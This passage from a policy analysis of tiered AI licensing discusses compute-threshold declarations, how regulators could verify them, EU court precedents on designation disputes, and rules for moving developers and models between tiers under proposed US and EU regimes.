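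*As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August on secret safety measures and on lawmakers who called the administration's strategy "ad-hoc". The NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

The White House finalised the testing framework that month but had not published it by 10 September, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the administration in September. But the administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

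VandeHei reported on 6 December that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models" and likened the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. ARI, which is campaigning for a law to replace the current practice, similarly writes that the administration regularly prevents releases "based on unspecified criteria". Neither names the models, so it is impossible to tell whether the classified benchmark was the reason or whether the developers could have refused. If both accounts are right, the United States already has something close to a licence for release, without a public rule on when a developer needs one.

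### The incentive to under-declare

Suppose a lower tier saves a company $50 million a year, and the fine for a false declaration is $1 million for each day it stands. If the regulator catches the company and fines it for the whole year, the company pays $365 million. Honesty is cheaper when:

yearly chance of being caught × $365 million > $50 million

The break-even chance is 50 ÷ 365, or about 14%. That looks achievable, but small changes to the example can raise it a lot.

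| Change to the example | Chance of being caught above which honesty pays |
|---|---|
| No change | 14% |
| The lower tier also earns the company $100 million through an earlier release | 41% |
| The regulator can prove only 90 days of the false declaration | 56% |
| The fine is $1 million in total | Honesty never pays |
| The company has only $40 million to lose | Honesty never pays |

The one-off fine is a realistic case, since New York's law sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers. A fine set as a percentage of turnover can also be too small. At 3%, a provider with €1 billion in turnover would pay €30 million, less than a saving of €50 million. The Commission's power to restrict a model's access to the market is probably the stronger threat.

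The chance of being caught may also be lowest where it matters most, because regulators usually inspect low tiers less. Suppose a low tier has 40 companies and the regulator audits four of them at random each year. Even if every audit found every lie, a company that lied would have only a 10% chance of being caught that year. If audits found 70% of lies, the regulator would have to audit eight companies a year to reach 14%.

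Deliberate undercounting is also hard to prove, because a developer just below a threshold can say that it misread the rules for counting compute, and it may be telling the truth. A law could reduce this problem by requiring a named executive to sign the declaration and list what the count leaves out. ARI already proposes that each developer name an officer responsible for its safety framework, and that officer could also sign the declaration. Personal liability, or the loss of a licence, may deter a company that could easily afford the fine.

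### How to check a declaration

A regulator can already do the simplest check, which is to ask for the developer's records and compare the model-based and hardware-based compute counts. This will reveal honest mistakes and careless lies, but a developer that falsifies one set of records can falsify the other to match.

Stronger checks use evidence the developer does not control. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that the EU, the UK and the former US order all relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical way to verify them. It also rated possible checks by how ready they are.

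| Check | What it adds | Main gap | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers' billing records | Chip-hours, chip types, power and network use | Misses chips the developer owns and work split among providers | Usable now |
| Power monitoring | Signs of a large data centre at work | Cannot tell AI training from, for example, climate simulation | Usable now for rough detection |
| Software that recognises AI training | Picks out training from other jobs | Nobody has tested it systematically against deliberate disguise | Usable now if the operator cooperates |
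| Identity checks on cloud customers | The people behind an account | A customer can go to several providers or countries | Near-term |
| Meters built into chips | A direct count of operations | No working prototype | Needs research |

The software identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. When training is rare, however, most of the jobs it flags may be something else. If 100 out of 10,000 large computing jobs were AI training and the software was right 95% of the time on both kinds of job, it would flag 95 of the training jobs along with 495 others. An official would have to look into about six flagged jobs to find one training run.

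Chip meters would solve more of the problem, but leading chip firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop them, and it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. Nvidia's H100 already counts its own operations, but its counters are meant for finding faults, and an owner could tamper with them through the chip's firmware.

Counting chips is cruder but more practical. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. A chip count puts an upper limit on what a company could have trained. A company with 2,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second could do at most 6.3 × 10²⁵ operations in a year, so it could not have crossed a threshold of 10²⁶ in that time without renting more chips. A company with 20,000 could have crossed it easily, but the count would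 not show whether it had. Inspectors can therefore use chip counts to clear small companies and spend more time on large ones.

Inspectors can interview staff and compare records with the machines. Of the eight proposals for international agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include on-site inspectors and six include challenge inspections, which let inspectors demand access to a suspected site. Three would have inspectors rerun parts of a declared job to see whether the results match, which is a good test of that job but can't reveal undeclared ones.

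Whistleblowers are the best source on undeclared training runs, since many employees would know about one. They need legal protection and somewhere to report, and the EU already has a reporting channel. Under ARI's plan, a whistleblower's report or a safety incident could prompt a special examination. Government staff would conduct all examinations at first because no healthy market of independent verifiers exists. If such a market develops, each developer would eventually choose one verifier for each kind of risk and the government would assign another, so that the developer could not rely on a friendly one.

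For now, a regulator would do best to require matching records from the developer and its cloud providers, keep a register of owners of large numbers of chips, inspect some companies at random and protect whistleblowers, none of which requires new hardware.

### Who assigns tiers in an international regime

National authorities are the obvious choice to assign tiers, because they can enter a company's offices, demand its records and fine it. But a government may want its own companies in a low tier, and a developer could move to the most lenient country. Two authorities could also place the same model in different tiers.

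A common body would apply one standard to everyone. The closest working example is the EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for all the member states. Leaving supervision to national authorities might have delayed it. 高 notes that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission about their single contact points for market surveillance. But a worldwide body would lack the legal system and court that EU members share.

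Such a body would find it hardest to get access to models. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the UK's AI Security Institute, as *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reported. It wanted a US review first, "because they're American companies", as quoted in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). If the United States hesitates to share models with a close ally, it is unlikely to give free access to an international body that includes China. Other countries may be wary of US review too. Ropes & Gray expect that submitting a model to the NSA could raise security concerns in a foreign developer's home country.

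National assignment under common review looks more achievable. The national authority would assign the tier and send the common body its compute count, test scores and reasons. The body would recheck a random sample and every case close to a threshold. It could send sealed test tasks for inspectors to run on the developer's own machines, so the weights would stay in the country. This arrangement fits Belfield's proposal for an international agency. The criteria could not be one government's secret, because the reviewers would need to be able to repeat the test.

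National authorities need some shared system because a developer can spread a run over several countries. Suppose the developer in the earlier worked example pre-trains its model in one country with 4.8 × 10²⁵ operations, does the reinforcement learning in a second with 3 × 10²⁵, and generates the synthetic data in a third with 2.5 × 10²⁵. The total is 1.03 × 10²⁶, which exceeds a 10²⁶ threshold, but each national authority sees less than half of the threshold amount.

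The country where the parent company is based could assign one tier to the whole run. The developer would register the run once and give its registration number to every data centre it used. Each host country would then report the compute used under that number to the common body, which would compare the total with the declaration. If the parent company's country had not joined the agreement, the host countries could assign the tier together and make it a condition of using their data centres. If a host country had not joined, the authorities would know how much compute was used there only from the developer's records, and could assume the most that the developer's chips in that country could have supplied.

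## Settling borderline and disputed cases

A developer can declare its figures honestly and still disagree with the authority about its tier. Most disagreements turn on one of four questions.

| Question in dispute | Example | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Is the number right? | The developer counts 9 × 10²⁵ operations, the regulator 1.1 × 10²⁶ | Chip logs and training records |
| Does the number mislead? | A run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations produced a mediocre model | Test results |
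| Whose number is it? | Two sister companies each did half of the training | Ownership records and contracts |
| Does the rule fit the case? | A model never stops training | An interpretation of the rule, or a new rule |

No court appears to have ruled yet on a tier assignment under an AI law. But EU courts have decided similar disputes about large online platforms, and the outcome often depended on which side had the burden of proof.

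### Disputes over the number

Sometimes the developer and the regulator accept every figure but disagree about what to count. In the earlier worked count, for example, the developer's tier depended on whether its synthetic data counted. Erben and colleagues identify the AI Act's term "cumulative compute" as a source of such difficulties. A regulator should settle such questions in published rulings that apply to everyone, because private rulings could put two companies with identical runs in different tiers.

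Disputes about facts are harder to settle when the records are poor, as the case of the fashion retailer Zalando shows. In April 2023 the European Commission designated Zalando's site under the Digital Services Act, which has a threshold of 45 million monthly users. The Act covers Zalando only as a platform for other sellers, not as a shop selling its own stock. Zalando had reported about 83 million users for the whole site, according to Courthouse News. It argued that only about 30 million should count, basing that figure on the value of other sellers' sales.

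The EU's General Court, which hears such challenges first, ruled against Zalando in September 2025. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal against the designation* (2025) explains that the company could not tell which users had seen other sellers' offers. When Zalando and another seller stocked the same item, they shared a product page, and shoppers learned who the seller was only after choosing, for example, a size. The Commission could therefore count all 83 million users. Zalando said it would appeal, according to Brandstätter's *Zalando to appeal court judgement on EU digital service law categorization* (2025).

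A regulator could count all of a developer's compute as training unless the developer's logs show otherwise. Suppose a developer's chips performed 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations in six months, and the developer says that 40% of them went to answering customers' questions. If its logs confirm this, its training total is 8.4 × 10²⁵, which is below a 10²⁶ threshold. If they don't, the regulator could count the full 1.4 × 10²⁶. Because only the developer can keep these logs, this is fair as long as the regulator says in advance which ones to keep.

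### Rebutting the EU's presumption

A developer may agree that its run used more than 10²⁵ operations but argue that the model does not belong in the systemic-risk tier. The European Commission's guidelines set out how to make this argument.

1. The developer submits its arguments with its notification, which also gives the compute estimate to two significant figures and explains the method.
2. It has to show that the model's capabilities do not match those of the most advanced models, or that the model poses no systemic risk for some other reason. The burden of proof is on the developer.
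3. The Commission decides whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. Before rejecting them, it must send a draft decision, let the developer respond and give it access to the file.
4. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the extra duties end when the developer learns of the decision.

The duties apply while the Commission is deciding, and the guidelines set no deadline for its answer. Even after acceptance, the developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can then reverse its decision. It can also designate the model later on other grounds.

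| Evidence | How the Commission treats it |
|---|---|
| Benchmark results, actual or forecast | Accepts them |
| Model size, data, training methods, expected tools | Strongly advises developers to include them |
| How far the compute exceeds 10²⁵ | Takes it into account |
| Safeguards, existing or planned | Does not accept them as grounds for an exemption |

The Commission does not accept safeguards because it holds that the model still poses the risk and the developer still has to manage it. Benchmark results also need careful reading. Martino Lena (2026) points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that developers decide for themselves what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and do not have to disclose these decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy to make these decisions visible. A licensing law could require a developer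 to list them in its rebuttal, since a low score means little if the developer stopped testing early.

Some developers with models above the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP should have a good case that their models are not among "the most advanced models". The Commission does not tie that phrase to a fixed level of capability, so the standard rises as models improve. Erben and colleagues recommend using compute thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, but about 30 models were already above 10²⁵ FLOP in April 2025. A new model just above the threshold could therefore be well behind the frontier.

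There appears to be no public record of a developer attempting a rebuttal in 2026, or of the Commission deciding one. The Commission handles these cases confidentially, so some may exist. The guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice could interpret the Act differently.

If the Commission has designated a model under Annex XIII, the developer can request a reassessment after six months, and again six months after each refusal. The developer must give detailed and objective reasons that have arisen since the decision. The guidelines do not mention this route for a developer whose rebuttal has failed.

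### How ByteDance's rebuttal failed

The closest precedent is the Digital Markets Act, which presumes that a company above certain thresholds is a "gatekeeper" between businesses and their customers. As under the AI Act, the company can respond with "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its case is exceptional.

ByteDance, which owns TikTok, tried this in 2023. Its annual EU turnover was below €7.5 billion, but its global market value exceeded the alternative threshold of €75 billion, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Take a Big Basket, Everyone Looks Small*. The Commission rejected its arguments without opening a full investigation, and the General Court upheld that decision in July 2024. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses the action brought by Bytedance (TikTok)* (2024) summarises the reasons.

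| ByteDance's argument | The court's answer |
|---|---|
| Most of its value came from China, and its EU turnover was low | Its global value and many EU users showed financial strength and the potential to earn from those users |
| It had no ecosystem of linked services, and many users also used rival networks | TikTok had quickly reached half the size of Facebook and Instagram, and young users spent more time on it |
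| It was a challenger whose features rivals had copied | It had strengthened its position despite the copies |

The court required ByteDance to show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumption was in doubt. It found that the Commission had made some mistakes, such as dismissing ByteDance's low EU turnover as irrelevant, but that these did not affect the result. ByteDance could not use evidence in court that it had not given the Commission. It also could not delay its duties, because the court had refused interim measures in February 2024 (General Court of the European Union, 2024).

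ByteDance appealed, and the Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled yet. In October 2026 its Advocate General, who advises the judges, recommended dismissing the appeal but addressed only some of ByteDance's arguments. *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past* (Schrepel, 2026) quotes the opinion as requiring arguments that are "genuinely compelling, with no easily identifiable weaknesses". If a company presented such arguments, the Commission would have to investigate before rejecting them.

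Schrepel objects that this reverses ordinary EU competition law, in which the authority has the burden of proof and companies can bring new evidence to court. For AI, the reversal makes sense when only the developer has the relevant records, but less sense when the authority relies on its own tests or on intelligence the developer can't see.

There are two reasons to be cautious about applying the ByteDance ruling to AI. First, the word "manifestly" is in the text of the Digital Markets Act, but for the AI Act it comes from the Commission's guidelines, so a developer could argue that the Commission has set the bar too high. Second, TikTok had years of user data when ByteDance made its case, whereas an AI developer may have to notify the Commission before training begins, when it has only forecasts. A licensing law should let developers add test results once they exist.

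### When companies win and authorities lose

Some companies have successfully rebutted designation under the Digital Markets Act. Wolters Kluwer notes that the Commission accepted Samsung's arguments about its web browser immediately. The Commission opened full investigations into Apple's iMessage and Microsoft's Bing, Edge and advertising service, and then designated none of them. So far, every rebuttal that led to a full investigation has succeeded.

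A rival can challenge an exemption in court. The browser company Opera argued that Edge, which comes installed on Windows, should have been designated a gatekeeper. The EU's General Court rejected this in September 2026, finding that the Commission was entitled to accept Microsoft's arguments (Stanciuc, 2026, *Opera loses EU court fight to have Microsoft Edge labelled a gatekeeper*). Rivals may be the only outsiders with the expertise and motive to challenge an AI developer's exemption, though some would do so to slow a competitor. A licensing law could let them submit evidence without letting them halt a training run.

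The authority also has to support its decisions with current evidence. In June 2026 the General Court annulled the designation of Meta's Marketplace, where Facebook users buy and sell goods. *The General Court annuls the decision designating Meta as a gatekeeper* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026) reports that the Commission had relied on three years of past data and had not properly analysed a limit on listings that Meta introduced five weeks before the designation. That limit removed the criterion the Commission had used to identify business users. A court could likewise annul an AI regulator's decision if the regulator ignored a developer's latest test results.

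The annulment made little practical difference because the Commission had already withdrawn Marketplace's status a year earlier, according to Euronews' *EU court partially sides with Meta in blow to European Commission* (2026). It came 33 months after the designation, and even ByteDance's expedited case took eight months. A training run may last only three months, so developers would need a faster first appeal, such as an independent technical panel that had to rule within 30 days, with the courts available afterwards.

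### Disputes over who the developer is

The FRONTIER Act adds affiliates' finances to a developer's own, so the definition of an affiliate matters. The July text before the U.S. House defines one as an entity that "controls another entity through an intermediary", or that is controlled by or under common control with the other entity through that intermediary. Read literally, this leaves out a parent company that owns its subsidiary directly. US securities rules avoid the problem by covering both direct and indirect control, and Congress could do the same.

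Suppose a group divides its AI work among three companies. One pre-trains a model with 7 × 10²⁵ operations, another adds 5 × 10²⁵ operations of reinforcement learning, and the third sells access to the model. Over 36 months, the group has taken in $6 billion and spent $12 billion on AI. A single company with these figures would be in the bill's top tier.

If the three companies count as affiliates, splitting the money among them has no effect, because the bill adds it back together. But the bill has no similar rule for compute, so each of the two training companies could say that it used less than the base tier's 10²⁶ operations. If they were right, the bill would not cover any company in the group, whatever the group's finances.

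The regulator could reply that the finished model took 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations in total, and that the company that completed it is responsible for all of them. The bill should settle this by requiring that the compute affiliates put into the same model be added together.

Other arrangements raise similar questions.

| Arrangement | Difficulty | A workable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Two companies each own half of a joint venture | Neither clearly controls it | Count the venture's run towards both owners |
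| A lab trains a model for a client | One company builds the model and another sells it | The lab needs the licence to train, the client the licence to release |
| Unrelated companies train a model in turn | Each stays below the threshold | The company that takes the total over the threshold needs the licence |
| A company splits itself in two | Each half falls below the threshold | Combine companies that shared owners or model weights in the past year |

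The AI Act already covers the client in the second row, because its definition of a provider includes anyone who has a model developed and puts it on the market under their own name. The FRONTIER Act refers to whoever "trained, or initiated the training of" the model, which clearly covers the lab but may or may not cover a client that ordered the run.

An AI regulator could decide whether two supposedly separate projects count as one by asking whether they share weights and serve the same product. The EU's General Court applied similar reasoning to Apple, which had argued that its App Store was several services, one for each type of device. In July 2026 the court held that it was a single service because every version connects app developers with users, according to Xinhua's *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper under Digital Markets Act* (2026).

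### Cases the rule did not foresee

Some cases will not fit the rule at all. A model might keep learning from its users after release, so its compute total rises every day. Thousands of volunteers might train a model together on their own computers, with no company in charge. Or a developer might connect several small models into a system that is much more capable than any one of them.

A regulator needs some power to deal with such cases, as the Commission has under Annex XIII. But if it could place any model in any tier, developers could not plan reliably. A temporary ruling would be a reasonable compromise. The regulator would publish its reasons, apply the ruling only from that day on, and let it lapse after a year unless it had become a general rule. For the model that keeps learning, the ruling might require a new danger test each time total compute grew by a quarter.

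### What applies while a dispute runs

Suppose 100 developers a year dispute their placement in a higher tier, and 70 of them turn out to be right. The law has to specify how to treat all 100 until their disputes are settled.

| Default during the dispute | Error it favours | Effect in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Higher tier | Over-inclusion | 70 harmless developers carry unnecessary duties |
| Lower tier | Under-inclusion | 30 risky developers operate without the safeguards |
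| Training up to a set point | Neither until that point, then over-inclusion | Only developers still waiting at that point have to stop |

The tier that applies during a dispute also affects how quickly the dispute ends. A developer treated as lower-tier benefits from delay, so it has a reason to start weak disputes and prolong them. If the higher tier applies, the regulator has little reason to hurry.

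EU law treats a developer that contests the presumption that it belongs in the higher tier as higher-tier from the start. For a model that the Commission designates under Annex XIII, the duties begin only when the developer learns of the decision. Starting in the higher tier works well for duties such as testing and incident reporting, which cost a wrongly classified developer some money but don't stop its work. It works less well for a licence to train, because the developer could not start the run.

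Allowing training up to a set point suits that case better. Suppose the law requires a licence for runs above 10²⁶ operations, and a developer planning a 90-day run of 1.5 × 10²⁶ disputes that it needs one. The regulator could let the developer train up to 10²⁶ operations, which would take 60 days at a steady pace. Until then, the run would be no larger than one that needs no licence. The regulator would have those two months to decide, and could test a saved copy of the model in the meantime.

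If the regulator missed the deadline, the developer would have to pause the run. With 20,000 chips at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour, each idle day would cost about $1 million. The law could therefore let the run continue to a second set point, say 1.2 × 10²⁶, if the regulator was late and the saved copy had passed its danger test.

Publishing weights needs a stricter default because nobody can reverse it. A developer that disputes its model's tier should have to keep the weights private until the dispute is over, even if it is allowed to offer the model as a service in the meantime.

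### Disputes between states

Under an international agreement, governments would also have disputes with each other. One might accuse another of hosting an unlicensed run, or two might place the same model in different tiers. A disagreement over tiers may be easy to resolve. If a model scores 60% on a 100-task test of dangerous capabilities when one country runs it and 66% when another does, chance alone could explain the difference. It would be more useful for the two countries to test the model together on 400 new tasks than to negotiate.

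Accusations against another country are harder to settle because the accuser may have learned of the training run from spies or satellites and may not want to reveal how. The United States faces a similar problem domestically with its classified benchmark, which the law firm Wilson Sonsini considers hard for developers to challenge. A foreign government would be even less willing than a developer to accept a finding based on evidence it could not see.

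One solution is to let states use secret intelligence to start an inspection but not to decide the case. The accusing state would name a site and a period, and the inspectors would collect their own evidence, starting with whatever reveals least about the site. Suppose a state accuses a data centre of performing more than 10²⁶ operations in 120 days. If inspectors find 1,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, the site could have done at most about 10²⁵, and they can reject the accusation without examining a model. If they find 20,000, the run was possible, and they would also need power records and job logs.

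If the host country refused access, the inspectors could apply the reasoning from the Zalando case and assume that the chips had performed as much computation as they could. The accused state should also not be able to block an inspection on its own. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty's executive council vote against it within 12 hours.

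Several bodies could settle a dispute between two states over a training run's tier. The International Court of Justice usually takes years and needs both states to accept its jurisdiction. The UN Security Council can act faster, but the United States and China, where many of the leading developers are based, can each veto its decisions. A panel of technical experts from uninvolved countries would be better able to determine how much compute the run used and which tier it belonged in.

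The member states would then have to decide how to respond to a violation, as the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency does when it reports a country to the Security Council. They could not force a major power to stop a training run, though they could refuse to sell it chips or to host its companies' training. Such a refusal would have little effect on a country that made its own chips and had enough data centres at home.

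## Moving a run or a company to another tier

A tier assignment can go out of date even if nobody disputed it at the time. The developer or its model may change, for example if further training makes the model better at hacking, or the regulator may move the threshold. A developer can plan around its own changes, but it doesn't control the threshold, so it needs notice of a new one.

### A plan for moving up during training

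The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, proposed a way to reclassify a training run while it is under way. Its Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of April 2024, a model act written for legislators to adopt, would have created a federal agency to run a four-tier system. Congress never passed it. The commentator Mowshowitz (2024) went through the act section by section in *RTFB*.

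| Tier | Which systems | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Low concern | No capability likely to pose a major security risk; at first, any system below 10²⁴ operations in its final training run | None |
| Medium concern | A small chance of acquiring such a capability; at first, any system from 10²⁴ upwards that is not in a higher tier | Register the training plan; test every month |
| High concern | Has such a capability, or is at or very near the frontier | Permits for hardware, training, weights and deployment |
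| Extremely high concern | The agency would write a definition within 12 months | The agency would write deployment rules within 30 months |

Suppose a company plans a run of 5 × 10²⁴ operations. It first registers who is training the model, where, for what purpose and the maximum compute they will use. It then tests the partly trained model each month on benchmarks the agency has listed. If the model scores 80% on any of them, the company has to stop training and report the result. The model then moves to the high-concern tier, and the company needs a permit to continue. A panel of three randomly chosen officials would decide on the permit within 60 days, and the company could appeal to a board and then to the courts.

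In this design, compute sets only the starting tier, and test results can change it before the model is finished. The distilled model in Case C, which took 3 × 10²⁴ operations, would have started in the medium tier and faced monthly tests, whereas the current US rules don't cover it.

But a month is a long gap in a three-month run. If a model scores 74% at the end of the second month and 86% at the end of the third, it probably passed 80% about two weeks before anyone knew. Repeated tests also produce more false alarms. A model with a true success rate of 75% has a 15% chance of scoring 80% or more on one 100-task test, but about a 62% chance of doing so at least once in six such tests. At the earlier rate of about $1 million a day for 20,000 idle chips, a 60-day stop would cost nearly $60 million. It would be better if a score of 80% triggered a longer test within a few days, and training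 stopped only if that test confirmed the result.

### Which criticisms of the act hold

Mowshowitz supported most of the act's core ideas, including stricter rules as models pass capability thresholds, but criticised many details. He thought the 10²⁴ threshold was too low. That objection looks weaker now than in 2024, because open models such as DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 have since come close to the frontier with less than 10²⁵ operations.

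He also found it odd that the registration form asked for the model's final benchmark scores before training had begun. The developer can't know the scores yet, but a forecast would be useful because a model that far exceeds its forecast deserves a closer look. The act's criteria for training permits already included the developer's theory of how capabilities would develop and its plan for dealing with surprises.

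Mowshowitz's complaint about the permits is more serious. The agency would have scored each application on a list of factors, including the applicant's reputation, but the act set no passing score. A company could rent its chips, train for two months and reach 80% without knowing what would satisfy the panel. Mowshowitz worried that officials could favour insiders or block companies they disliked. Regulators who can stop a run halfway should publish the conditions for restarting it before the run begins.

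The penalties would also have discouraged companies from reporting. Improving a frontier model without a permit was a misdemeanour, with six months to a year in prison, while training after the agency had refused a permit was a felony, with 10 to 25 years. A company that reached 80% and didn't report it therefore risked much less than one that reported it, was refused a permit and kept training. Deliberately lowering a benchmark score to avoid scrutiny was also only a misdemeanour. Mowshowitz wanted to make it a felony, and he is right that it is at least as serious as lying on an application, because the score can decide the tier.

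He is only partly right about appeals. He thinks the priority should be never to approve a dangerous model by mistake, yet the act gave companies several chances to win approval. If the panel, the board and the courts each wrongly approved 5% of dangerous applications, and their mistakes were independent, about 14% would get through. But a company that has stopped a run because of a false alarm needs a way to correct the error. Limiting appeals to new evidence and procedural mistakes would help with both problems.

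### Changes after training

A finished model can also need to move to a higher tier. The table compares the requirements in the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, with a possible rule for a licensing regime.

| Change | Who can notice first | FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Possible start of higher-tier duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better tools or prompting | Users and outside testers | New report only if the developer changes how it deploys the model | When a new test confirms the gain |
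| New post-training | The developer | Added compute counts towards 10²⁶; possibly a new report | Before the new version is in use |
| Release of the weights | The developer | New report by the time of release, if the change calls for a risk assessment | Before release |
| Serious incident | The developer or the victim | Report within 72 hours | When a new test shows the tier is too low |
| Stolen weights | The developer's security staff | Report within 72 hours | Immediately |
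| Merger or purchase | Both companies | Combined finances count at the next monthly check; 90 days to comply | On the day of the merger, for security and incident reporting |

Better tools are the hardest change to catch, because nobody retrains the model and its developer may not be involved. For example, if a third party publishes free software that helps models plan long attacks, and it raises one model's score on the earlier danger test from 55% to 68%, that model now belongs in the higher tier, which starts at 62%. The regulator could take responsibility for catching these changes by retesting leading models every six months with the best public tools, and outsiders could submit evidence between tests.

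New post-training is easier to account for, since the developer knows exactly what it has done. If a developer applies 2 × 10²⁵ operations of reinforcement learning to a model it trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, the total passes 10²⁶ and the company enters the bill's base tier. That tier has no grace period, so the company must publish a report by the time it deploys the new version.

The bill gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident, starting when it has good reason to believe that one has occurred. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency. The bill does not link these reports to a change of tier. A prompt retest is fairer than an automatic move to a stricter tier, which would be a mistake because it would give companies a reason to hide incidents.

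Theft of a model's weights has much the same effect as publishing them, except that the developer doesn't choose when it happens. The stricter test limit for open models, 52% in the earlier example, should therefore apply as soon as the weights are stolen. Moving to a higher tier can't bring the weights back, but it would require fuller tests, and hospitals, banks and software companies could learn from the results what to prepare for.

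A merger can immediately move a developer to another tier. If one base-tier developer buys another and each has spent $600 million on AI over three years, their combined $1.2 billion passes the spending test for large developers. The bill should specify whether an affiliate's spending before the purchase counts, because the current text doesn't.

If a large developer sells a frontier model on its own, a buyer that only runs the model might have no duties under the bill, which covers companies that train one. The regulator would probably hear of the sale, because the developer must renew its registration by the date of the transfer.

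Companies that enter the large tier have 90 days to publish a safety framework, hire an auditor and register. Very large developers have 90 days to hire a licensed assessor, or until a year after the regulator licenses the first assessor with room for clients, whichever is later. Ninety days is reasonable for a company that has simply grown, but it would be too long for a release of weights, which nobody can undo.

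### How a rolling window works

The bill updates the 36-month totals for its two upper tiers on the first day of every month. Suppose a base-tier developer has spent $20 million a month for years, so its 36-month total is $720 million. It then raises its spending to $45 million a month, and the total grows by $25 million a month because each new month replaces an old one at $20 million. After 14 months it cuts back to $20 million a month. Its revenue stays above $50 million throughout.

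| Date | Spending over the previous 36 months | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| Before the increase | $720 million | Base |
| After 11 months at the higher rate | $995 million | Base |
| After 12 months | $1.02 billion | Large |
| After 14 months, when the company cuts back | $1.07 billion | Large |
| 22 months after the cut | $1.07 billion | Large |
| 24 months after the cut | $1.02 billion | Large |
| 25 months after the cut | $995 million | Base |

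The total stays the same for 22 months after the cut, because each new month costs $20 million, the same as the old month it replaces in the window. The total starts to fall only when the expensive months begin to leave the window.

The 90-day grace period runs from the start of the thirteenth month, so the company's new duties begin about a month after it has cut its spending, and they last about two years. Starting the duties this late looks odd but is defensible, because the company still has whatever it built with the money. The grace period is harder to justify here, because a company that sets its own budget can work out its entry date almost a year ahead and could have a safety framework ready by that date.

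### Leaving a tier

How long the company stays in the tier depends heavily on how far it cuts. The last column shows what would happen if it could leave only when its total fell below a separate exit threshold of $800 million.

| Monthly spending after the cut | Leaves with a single $1 billion threshold | Leaves with an $800 million exit threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $25 million | After 32 months | Never |
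| $20 million | After 25 months | After 33 months |
| $10 million | After 8 months | After 24 months |
| Nothing | After 4 months | After 14 months |

A lower exit threshold stops companies from moving repeatedly between tiers. With a single threshold, a company whose total alternated between $1.01 billion and $990 million from month to month would change tiers each time. Its auditor might start work under one set of duties and finish under another. The bill grants a 90-day grace period only when a company "first qualifies", so on a literal reading the duties would return immediately if the company re-entered the tier.

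The first row shows the drawback. A company that settles at $25 million a month has a 36-month total of $900 million and never leaves the tier, while a rival that has always spent that much never enters it. The law could limit this unfairness by releasing any company that stays below $1 billion for a full year.

The last row shows why a minimum stay is also useful. Under a single threshold, a company that stops spending on AI development leaves the tier after four months. It may still be selling a powerful model, but the cost of serving customers doesn't count toward the threshold. If every company had to stay in the tier for at least 24 months after entering, this one would remain for 22 months after it stopped spending, which is long enough for at least one full audit.

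Lower spending does not make an existing model safer, but a company that leaves the large tier would no longer have a duty under the bill to follow its safety framework, even for models it trained while in that tier. It would be better to keep that duty for those models as long as the company uses or sells them, and let the company-wide duties end.

A company cannot leave the bill's base tier in this way, because the tier covers any company that "has trained" a frontier model, with no time limit. A company that trained one in 2026 and then turned to other work would still be a frontier developer in 2036. This does little harm, because most base-tier duties arise only when a company deploys a model or has an incident.

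### When an old model becomes ordinary

A model that was among the best in the world when it entered a tier may be unremarkable three years later. If models never leave, the regulator's workload keeps growing. With 30 new models a year, an upper tier would contain 150 after five years. If each model left after two years, the tier would never contain more than about 60.

Age and rank are poor reasons to move a model to a lower tier, because newer models don't make an old one less dangerous. The developer should have to show that the model itself is below the danger level or that the danger has shrunk.

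Old test scores are not enough to move a model to a lower tier, because tools and prompting methods have improved since. The developer should repeat the danger test with current tools. The result should fall below the threshold by the same margin required of new models, which allows for chance and hidden ability. To show that the danger has shrunk, the developer could point to changes in the outside world. If a model's hacking ability depended on 40 known software flaws and companies have fixed nearly all of them, the model should score lower on a new test against up-to-date systems.

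A clean safety record is weaker evidence than it seems. A model that has had no serious incidents in a year could still have a true rate as high as three a year, at the usual 95% confidence level. The record may also be clean because of safeguards that a lower tier might let the developer remove.

Regulators have their own reasons to hesitate before moving a model to a lower tier. If the model then causes harm, everyone will know which official approved the move, whereas few people will notice the burden of leaving it where it was. Someone may also find a harmful new use for the model a year later, and if the developer has published the weights by then, the regulator can't reverse the decision.

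Moving down in stages would make these decisions easier. The regulator could first drop the most burdensome duties, such as approval for every update, and keep incident reporting and protection of the weights. If retests after six and twelve months were still below the limit, it could lift the rest. At every stage, the regulator would decide separately whether the weights could be published. It should also have a deadline, perhaps 60 days, so that it can't refuse a request by not answering.

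### Who can change the thresholds

Thresholds become outdated as training gets more efficient, so a law needs a way to revise them. Existing and proposed laws differ on who can revise the thresholds and whether they can be raised, lowered or both.

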